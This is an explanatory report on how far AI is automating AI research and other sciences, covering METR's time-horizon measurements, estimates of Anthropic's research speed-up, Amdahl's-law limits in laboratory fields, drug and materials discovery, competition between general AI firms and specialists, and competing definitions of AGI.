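METR's time horizon is the best-known outside measure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish much faster than people do.

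A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of its attempts at two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

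By the spring of 2026, models were becoming too capable for the test to measure reliably. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 were eight hours or longer, and by May it considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in November METR added tasks that take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. According to Anthropic, time horizons have been doubling about every four months, down from every seven months. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that.

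The trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but plausible systematic errors in the human times could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, whereas above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Current models are far past 30 minutes, so this matters more for the early part of the trend than for the recent part.

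It is much less clear how well the horizon carries over to real research. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the people it tests know as little about the project as a new contractor would. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison relies on a conversion from another capability index, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when it is checked automatically. Even a 24-hour horizon would therefore not mean that an AI could replace a researcher for three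 working days.

### Research judgment

AI does best when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't show how much faster Anthropic can train its real models, but the comparison with the researcher is fair.

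Anthropic has also given Claude a more open-ended problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers score a method by how much of the gap it closes between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A team of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

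To test smaller decisions, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. Because the moments were chosen for the researcher's mistakes, a score of 50% does not indicate human-level judgment. At another 127 moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. The test is better evidence that models are improving than that they have good judgment.

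Models did worse on the judgment tasks in METR's November update. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results may be compatible with Anthropic's, because in Anthropic's tests someone had already chosen the problem, whereas the designer of an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring. Training may also explain part of the difference, because no computer can check whether a research direction was a good choice.

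### Whether AI progress has sped up

None of these measurements shows directly that AI is improving faster. One approach is to ask researchers how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such surveys have a poor record. METR (2026) objected in May that an earlier Anthropic survey had too small a sample and questions too coarse to show much about risk. In its own survey that month, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew how often people overestimate the benefit.

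A controlled experiment would give better evidence, but it has become difficult to run. METR (2026) reported in February that a growing number of developers refused to take part in its productivity study because they did not want to work without AI. Those who remained were probably the ones AI helped least. Many also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long any single task took.

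METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on company records of benchmarks, training compute and headcount, and on about fifteen interviews. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff did the work between August and October. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

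The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. This may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

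Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Unreleased models are an important part of the case for acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the internal models make that reading hard to sustain.

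Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. The company's public estimate in August was lower, describing the speed-up from AI as significant but less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), an unpublished version of the company's report gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A doubling seems the best single estimate for Anthropic, but only for well-specified tasks, and the 1.4 from the wider data is a good reason not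 to treat it as settled.

### Why more automation may not mean faster progress

Even a doubling is much smaller than an eightfold increase in code. The usual explanation is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process nobody has sped up limit the speed of the whole. Suppose a project takes ten hours, four of them coding. If AI codes ten times as fast, the project takes 6.4 hours, which is only about 1.6 times as fast, and even with instantaneous coding it would take six hours.

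At Anthropic, human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing so much of the code, and staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company's supply of compute had also grown a lot, so agents were not the only cause.

People who study automation disagree about whether such bottlenecks will last. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to a high degree of automation and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, because the groups start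 from different assumptions about what AI research consists of. Someone who thinks engineering is the hard part will read Anthropic's figures as the start of a rapid acceleration, while someone who thinks progress depends on a few people with unusually good ideas will expect the same figures just before a plateau.

Anthropic leans towards the first view, arguing that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. METR's assessment offers some support, since METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The 2026 evidence has clearly weakened the case for an early plateau, but it gives less support to the claim that AI can choose research directions, which is where many sceptics expected automation to stop.

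### Distance from full automation

On Ajeya Cotra's scale, AI research is probably still below adequacy, the point at which AI could just barely keep the research going alone, because OpenAI's agents still need help with most of their successful tasks of half a day or more. METR's estimates allow a rough check on parity, the point at which losing the AI would slow research more than losing the people. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, removing AI would cut the pace by 40%, from 2 to about 1.2, not counting any help AI gave before October 2025. Removing the people would still stop nearly all of the research. A company can therefore double its pace and still be far from parity, although the gap could shrink quickly once agents stopped needing help.

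Forecasts of full automation mostly fall in 2027 and 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it describes a system that works under human supervision, so it could meet the target without full automation in Cotra's sense. In Anthropic's account, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark expect that in 2027 AI could handle tasks that take a person weeks. They think AI able to build its own successor could arrive before most institutions are ready for it. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be near full automation by the end of that year. His projection rests on few data points, and the last few per cent of the work may be much harder to automate than the first 26. But cautious forecasts have not done well either. Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent analyst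 of AI timelines, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Several results would count against these dates. An automated researcher by March 2028 would look unlikely if, at the end of 2027, agents still needed correcting on most day-long tasks or still did almost none of the high-level planning. Continued hiring of researchers would also be evidence against the dates, because a company that could lose its entire technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter would have little reason to recruit more. Some evidence already supports the sceptics. According to Naam, the length of task that OpenAI's agents could complete reliably in its own research grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

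## Automating research in other fields

AI researchers can test most of their ideas on a computer. In many other fields, a test requires a laboratory, a particle accelerator or several hundred patients, and better software does little to make it faster. Forethought therefore expects AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology more than particle physics or drug development. The size of the difference depends on how a research project spends its time.

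### The steps of a research project

A laboratory that wants a new drug against antibiotic-resistant bacteria starts by choosing a question, such as how the bacteria spread their resistance. AI can already help a good deal with this. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, and his team had worked on such a question for most of a decade when he described it in 2024 to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. The team had not published its answer. Google DeepMind reports that Co-Scientist produced five possible explanations within two days, and its top-ranked one matched the team's own, which was that some superbugs pick up tails from viruses and use them to jump between host species.

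Having that hypothesis at the start could have saved the team years. The team would still have needed experiments to tell five plausible explanations apart, and Penadés could recognise the right one only because his team had already done those experiments.

Next, the laboratory designs its test, deciding which strains and compounds to use, how many repeats it needs and what result would count against the hypothesis. This is mostly reading, calculation and writing, which AI can do in hours. Running the test involves physical steps that take time. Bacteria have to grow, a person or a robot has to fill the plates, and suppliers may need weeks to deliver an unusual compound. AI can then analyse the data in minutes, but the laboratory may have to repeat the experiment to find out whether an effect is real.

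Turning the result into a product often takes longest. A drug needs animal studies, trials in people, a manufacturing process and a regulator's approval. AI can draft the application and help find suitable patients, but if a trial has to follow them for a year, AI can't shorten that period.

Let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes into cognitive work, and *a* the number of times faster AI does that work. If everything else takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

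1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*a*)

This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole project instead of a programmer's week. If *a* is 100, a project that is 40% cognitive work becomes about 1.7 times as fast, and one that is 90% cognitive work becomes about 9 times as fast. Improving the AI further would hardly speed up the first project, because the other 60% of the work would take as long as before.

The formula describes how long one project takes. A laboratory may care more about how many projects it completes, and scientists who spend less time on desk work can spend more time in the lab. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) estimates this output for a fixed research budget. Its economists classified about 207,000 research sessions with Claude, surveyed 528 scientists and modelled three scenarios. The table gives the increases in output, as reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) and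 in a Chinese account, 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026).

| Field | Today's AI, if everyone adopted it | AI does 75% of the non-physical work | AI does all of the non-physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 1.96 times | about 8 times | 15–16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | about 7 times | 15–16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 2–3 times | 3–4 times |

Chemistry gains less because researchers in the laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work, compared with about 4% in most fields. The ceiling of 16 is the ratio of labour cost to the cost of the AI that replaces it. According to 新智元, the model assumes a researcher costs $95 an hour, an AI agent costs $30 an hour, and the agent needs 0.2 hours to save the researcher one hour. At those rates, $6 of AI replaces $95 of labour, a ratio of about 16. Halving the price of AI would double the ceiling.

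The figures for partial automation look high. Suppose AI did the 60% of chemistry that is not physical for a sixteenth of the cost, while the physical work stayed the same. Output would be 2.3 times as high, not three to four times. For computer science, with 75% of the work automated, the same calculation gives 3.4 times, not 8. The model apparently allows cheap steps to substitute for scarce ones, so that a chemist with far more analysis needs less laboratory work to reach the same result. The gains in laboratory science depend heavily on whether such substitution is possible.

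### Whether better judgement can replace experiments

There is a good case that it is true to some extent. The formula assumes that a project needs the same experiments whoever plans it, but many experiments fail or teach researchers nothing, and someone with better judgement would skip some of these. If better planning divides the physical work by *k*, the first term of the formula becomes (1 − *p*)/*k*. For the project that is 40% cognitive work, halving the experiments raises the speed-up from 1.7 to 3.3, and cutting them to a third raises it to 4.9, both of which are more than faster thinking alone could achieve.

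Savings in one step do not always carry over to the whole project. Khosravirad's *Researcher in the Age of AI* cites drug searches in which AI raised the hit rate, the share of tested compounds that look promising, by 300%, so each hit took a quarter as many tests. But if physical work makes up 60% of a project and this screening accounts for only 10 of those 60 percentage points, the overall speed-up rises only from 1.7 to 1.9. Some experiments are also done to convince other people. A regulator will want to see a trial however confident the company is about the outcome.

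So far, AI seems to be producing ideas faster than laboratories can test them. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). Nearly half used AI every day. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

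Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week would allow someone to do at most 1.2 times as much. The net gain may be smaller, because scientists spend some of the saved time checking the AI's work, as Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out. The time savings are also the scientists' own estimates, and AI researchers have tended to overestimate how much AI helps them. AI also helps scientists less in the laboratory than at their desks, as Hall notes in the Scientific American article *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

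A growing backlog could mean that testing is now the bottleneck, or just that ideas have become easy to generate and many are not worth testing. If AI were good at ranking hypotheses, a scientist could test the best few and ignore the rest. Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift towards safer questions, which is a poor sign because scientists often learn little from an experiment that is almost certain to work.

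Scientists have not yet tested AI's judgement much, because they mostly use it for other things. The scientists in Anthropic's survey considered generating ideas the most important activity for new discoveries, but it made up only 4.2% of their research sessions in Claude, according to Radar Digital. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. But when these scientists were looking for a direction, they often asked ChatGPT to propose one.

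Anthropic's study also found a correlation of 0.78 between how good AI is at a research task and how well the task suits reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. In *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서*, a Korean summary of the study, Park (2026) cautions that language models produced most of the study's main measures, so some of the agreement may reflect the models' assumptions about themselves. But the pattern fits the results in actual fields fairly well.

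### Mathematics

In mathematics almost all the work is cognitive, and a computer can check the answer. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI, or people working with it, resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in about six months of 2026, more than mathematicians had resolved between 1992 and 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

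The largest batch came from OpenAI, which gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October published results on 372 of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that 63% were complete solutions and another 27% solved special cases. They estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failure cost about as much as each success, the total was $400,000 to $4 million, far less than the cost of one large drug trial.

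OpenAI's model got results on only about 9% of the problems, but a failed proof wastes only a little computing. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, explains that mathematicians can have AI generate huge numbers of candidate solutions because checking each one costs almost nothing. In biomedicine, every test is slow and expensive, and often settles only part of the question. Testing 4,000 drug candidates in people to find 372 that had some effect would bankrupt a laboratory and harm many patients.

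Checking results takes some work in mathematics too. About 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof in Lean, the proof-checking program. For these, someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem, and for the others mathematicians have to read the proof itself. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level.

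Finding out what the results are good for is still slow. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 results. He is sure that mathematicians who understood the ideas in these papers would do new things with them, some of practical value, but understanding takes time unless people leave that to AI as well. Cryptography is an exception, since a mathematical weakness in a code can have immediate practical effects.

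Theoretical physics looks similar. The science writer Matt von Hippel, a former physicist, challenged AI companies to calculate how particles scatter in a simplified theory, to a very high order of precision. He thought the calculation, which came from his old subfield, would need an impractical amount of computing. His *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (2026) describes how Claude completed it a month later.

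The physicist Matthew Schwartz had more trouble finding good questions than getting answers. With Claude he built BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations, and found uses for it in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) recounts that the early connections to these fields were often correct but scientifically unremarkable, and that they improved once experts steered the work towards questions their colleagues cared about. As the other steps of research take less work, choosing the question becomes a larger share of the total.

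### Materials and proteins

An automated laboratory is meant to speed up the physical steps of experiments. An AI system writes a batch of experiments as instructions for machines. Robots mix the ingredients, instruments measure what happens, and the AI uses the results to choose the next batch. The robots can work through the night and run thousands of small experiments at the same time.

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to one of Ginkgo's automated laboratories to find a cheaper way to make a protein. They used a cell-free method, which runs the machinery of cells in a test tube without living cells. Over six rounds, the system tried more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost by 40% compared with the best earlier method. People still had to handle the reagents and improve the protocols, and the experiment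 covered only one protein.

An AI that runs six rounds of about 6,000 reactions each can learn from the results only six times, far fewer than if it ran 36,000 experiments in a row. More robots make each round bigger, but the AI still has to wait for the reactions to finish. The time per round therefore limits an automated laboratory in much the same way as training time limits the software feedback loop. Cell-free reactions take hours, but testing how a battery ages over a thousand charges takes so much longer that an AI planner can learn from only a few rounds a year.

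*Researcher in the Age of AI* cites more dramatic results, including automated laboratories that identified new battery chemistries in weeks instead of years, at about a tenth of the cost. It also cites success rates above 90% in some protein engineering. Both results concern early steps in development. A battery maker still has to show that a new material survives years of use and that a factory can produce it by the tonne, and automating the discovery makes neither task much easier.

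There is little good evidence on how AI changes the output of a working materials laboratory. The best-known study of the question, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers of MIT in 2024, is not reliable. MIT later said that it had no confidence in the study's data or conclusions, according to an editor's note to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

Still, automated laboratories weaken the argument that physical work sets a fixed limit. Anthropic's ceiling of three to four times for the laboratory sciences assumes that people still do the physical work. Robots could raise that ceiling a lot where manual work is the bottleneck, but much less where researchers are waiting for a reaction to finish, a crystal to form or cells to grow.

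### Drugs

AI has made the early part of drug discovery much faster. FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, built a system called Robin that reads the literature, proposes experiments and analyses the results. Robin identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already approved in Japan, as a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Blekhman writes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Robin and another AI system, Co-Scientist, did in hours the reading, planning and data analysis that would typically take a research team weeks or months.

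Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* reports that finding new uses for approved drugs is one of the main hopes for such systems. Reusing a drug saves more than the time spent coming up with the idea, because companies already know a good deal about the drug's safety. But the evidence for ripasudil against macular degeneration came from cells in a laboratory, and only a trial can show whether it protects patients' sight.

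A few drugs designed with AI have got further. In June 2025 the company Insilico Medicine published a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a lethal scarring of the lungs. AI helped find both the protein that the drug acts on and the drug molecule. The trial included 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group that took 60 milligrams once a day and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than twenty patients, and approval will require larger and longer trials.

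Insilico took about 18 months to get from the start of the project to a candidate molecule, then more than four years to publish results in 71 people. Even if better AI had reduced the first stage to a day, the total time would have fallen by only about a quarter. In its annual AI Index, Stanford HAI (2026) similarly says that across the field, AI can propose large numbers of new molecules, but testing them remains slow and expensive.

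More drug candidates may not lead to more drugs. Kratsios (2026) notes in *Science*, a White House report on American research, that funding for biomedical research has grown enormously since the 1990s while the number of drug approvals has stayed flat. If clinical trials are the bottleneck, finding many more molecules would mostly leave more of them waiting to be tested.

The argument about judgement also applies to trials, and is probably the best reason for optimism about drugs. Only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials wins approval. If AI could choose candidates well enough to raise this to one in three, each approved drug would require less than a third as many trials. Better drugs would also need smaller trials, since an effect twice as large can be shown with about a quarter as many patients. But patients would still have to take each drug for as long as the disease requires,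 so a company with excellent judgement might bring out several times as many drugs, with each taking almost as long as before. Too few AI-designed drugs have finished large trials to tell whether their success rate is higher.

### General models against specialists

Competitors in these races have different strengths. The general AI companies have the best models. Specialist start-ups know one problem well and sometimes have their own laboratories. Established firms have money, factories and experience with regulators. American companies spend about $700 billion a year on research and development, according to Kratsios, more than three times as much as government and universities combined. Universities and public laboratories have trained scientists and some equipment that no start-up could afford, and governments are now building national programmes around them.

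The general AI companies are starting to compete with the specialists. In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Science, an app that combines the software scientists commonly use with access to computing (Anthropic, 2026). Mackenzie reported in The Scientist that early users worked faster with the app but had to catch its mistakes. At the same time, Anthropic announced its own drug discovery programme for neglected diseases. R&D World notes that the company did not say what it would do with promising candidates once they were ready for clinical trials. It sees the programme mainly as a way to win credibility with the drug companies that Anthropic wants as customers.

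Software expertise alone gives a specialist company little protection from competitors. OpenAI's mathematical results needed no private data, and a general-purpose model sold by Anthropic did von Hippel's calculation. A start-up whose product is a general model with some instructions for chemists can lose its advantage when the next general model is released. It may also depend on a competitor for its best tool, as Physical Superintelligence depended on Anthropic.

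Specialised models, which are trained for one scientific task such as predicting a protein's shape or tomorrow's weather, are safer from competition with general models for now. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use them about as much as coding assistants, and for largely different tasks. General models write, code and analyse, while specialised ones make predictions in their own field. The two complement each other, so a better general model can make a specialised one more useful. But specialised models do not always come from specialist companies. Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, the best known of them, as well as the general model Gemini.

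Private data gives stronger protection. Stanford HAI finds that the clearest AI breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science. But much of that data is public. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that scientists had spent decades depositing in an open database, so the data helped the whole field without giving any one company an advantage.

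Helix, a genomics company, is in a better position. It has more than 500,000 records that link people's genes to their medical histories, and expects to have several million. It has also connected them to Claude Science, according to a testimonial on the product page for Anthropic's *Claude Science (beta)*. Helix keeps the data, but researchers increasingly work inside Anthropic's app. If several AI companies offer models of similar quality, Helix can connect its data to all of them and negotiate a higher price. If one company is far ahead, researchers will go wherever its model is, and Helix will have less bargaining power. Specialists therefore benefit when the race to automate AI research is close.

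The need for a laboratory is a weaker barrier to general AI companies than it seems, because they can rent one. OpenAI, for example, used Ginkgo's existing automated laboratory to improve a protein recipe. Ginkgo gets paid for the work, but its advantage could shrink if AI companies used the results of many such projects to train their own models. Contracts over who may keep and reuse experimental data could therefore matter as much as the laboratory equipment.

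Data that took a long time to collect are the hardest for rivals to reproduce. As automated laboratories spread, a rival with enough money will be able to repeat 36,000 chemical reactions in a few weeks, but it will still need ten years to repeat a ten-year study of patients, however good its model is. Neither OpenAI nor a well-funded start-up can quickly produce the decades of trial records that an established drug company has, though they may be able to buy them.

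## Does automated AI research lead to general intelligence?

A much better general model would help researchers in every field at once. If automated AI research soon led to AGI, the winner of the AI-research race could enter the race in every other field with better researchers than anyone else. Many people at the leading AI companies expect something like this. How plausible it is depends partly on what they mean by AGI.

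### Three definitions

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but which work is most valuable changes over time. Togelius (2024) argues in *On the "economic definition" of AGI* that once machines do some kind of work better than people, it loses much of its value and people find other work. A thousand years ago most people farmed, but in rich countries very few do now. If AI has to outperform people at whatever work is most valuable at the time, it could take over one job after another for decades without meeting the definition. Counting only the jobs that existed in a particular year would solve this, but the charter doesn't name a year.

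Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes cost in his definition of AGI. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) defines it as AI "smart enough to do the work humans can do, at a competitive cost". A customer could give such an AI a task and expect competent work, as she would from a skilled contractor. AI that did a lawyer's work for ten times a lawyer's fee would not qualify. Binder wrote in August 2026 that existing systems were "not close to AGI" and that he had tried to automate his own job without success.

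Ajeya Cotra tries to avoid the term "general intelligence" because she finds it so vague. In Planned Obsolescence she proposes a different milestone, a self-sufficient population of AI systems that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. To keep running, they would have to repair the power grid and the buildings that house their chips. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power plants. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

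Self-sufficiency depends on what people have built and handed over, as well as on what AI can do. Even if AI could run power plants, it would not be self-sufficient while people still ran them all. Cotra doesn't see this as a flaw, because she expects companies to automate the production of AI within a couple of years of having AI that can do it. She thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

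A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another.

| Imaginary system | OpenAI's AGI | Binder's AGI | Cotra's self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people at most valuable work but costs more than they do; people run its power plants | Yes | No | No |
| Does every job better and more cheaply than people, who still run its mines and power plants | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps its own chips, robots and power plants going without people, but very wastefully | Perhaps | No | Yes |

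People disagree just as much about real systems. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Yet three days after the launch, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* (2026) reported that OpenAI executives considered the company 80% of the way to AGI and expected to have an internal AGI system by the end of the year.

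### What a vague finish line does to a race

For years, a good deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a contract under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI as OpenAI systems able to earn its early investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. That test is fairly precise, but it measures profit rather than general ability. A company could earn $100 billion from AI that only wrote code, or build AI that could do everything and earn much less because rivals kept prices down.

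In October 2025, with billions of dollars at stake, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. They dropped the idea six months later. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would now continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

Governments have no test either. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, Michael Froman, the president of the Council on Foreign Relations, asks how anyone would know that a country had reached AGI, and whether the United States is pursuing the wrong goal while China follows a different course.

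A race towards a vague goal is hard to end because no country can be sure whether it has won or lost. Competitors can also choose whichever definition suits them when they need investors or political support. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) notes that researchers dispute the meaning of both "intelligence" and "generality". But dropping the term "AGI" would leave the competition largely unchanged, because the companies want cheap cognitive labour whatever they call it. People who debate whether automated AI research leads to AGI mostly have something like Binder's definition in mind.

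### Why AI research might come first

The usual argument that automated AI research leads to general intelligence is about speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, told 80,000 Hours that the companies plan to automate AI research first so they can go faster. They could then use the faster research to automate everything else.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy, where AI can just barely carry on alone, within a couple of years, and would not be shocked if it already had. Parity could take another couple of years. The leading company would then effectively have millions of researchers instead of thousands, and she thinks this would speed up progress so much that supremacy would follow within another year. Together, these intervals put supremacy in AI research about five years away, around 2031. AI production, which includes everything from mines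 to chip factories, would pass the same thresholds later.

The step from research to production depends on how much data AI needs to learn. Cotra expects the AI systems that come out of this process to learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Suppose a certain fault occurs 50 times a year in a chip factory, and a model needs 50,000 examples to learn how to repair it. Collecting them in one factory would take a thousand years. If a better model needed only a thousandth as many, it would take one year. If AI could learn from so few examples, automating AI production would mainly require installing it in enough places and building enough robots.

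If the premise is wrong, the sequence could stop after its first half. A company might have excellent automated AI researchers and still have to gather data for every other job separately. Cotra bases her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI on more than this premise. She told Lee that she also expects companies to automate the physical side of AI production while they automate the research.

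### Learning without practice

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but doubts that much else will quickly follow. Reed argues that AI gets good at what it can practise. If a company keeps its AI in a data centre, largely separate from the economy, the AI has no way to practise curing Alzheimer's disease or running a large corporation.

Reed points to how companies now add skills to their models. Much of the progress comes from practice environments, which are automatically scored tasks that a model attempts repeatedly. Mechanize, a start-up that sells them, says each one takes an engineer a week to build and targets a single observed weakness in a leading model. If reinforcement learning improved AI's abilities generally, he would have expected the companies to show this by now. He therefore sees no reason why AI's abilities should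 suddenly stop being uneven when AI research is automated.

Reed thinks coding is special because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the work. Training a model on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write persuasively about strategy in the board game Dominion but doesn't play it very well. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, people would have had to spend tens of billions of hours producing examples for AI to learn to code. He thinks most jobs are in that position today.

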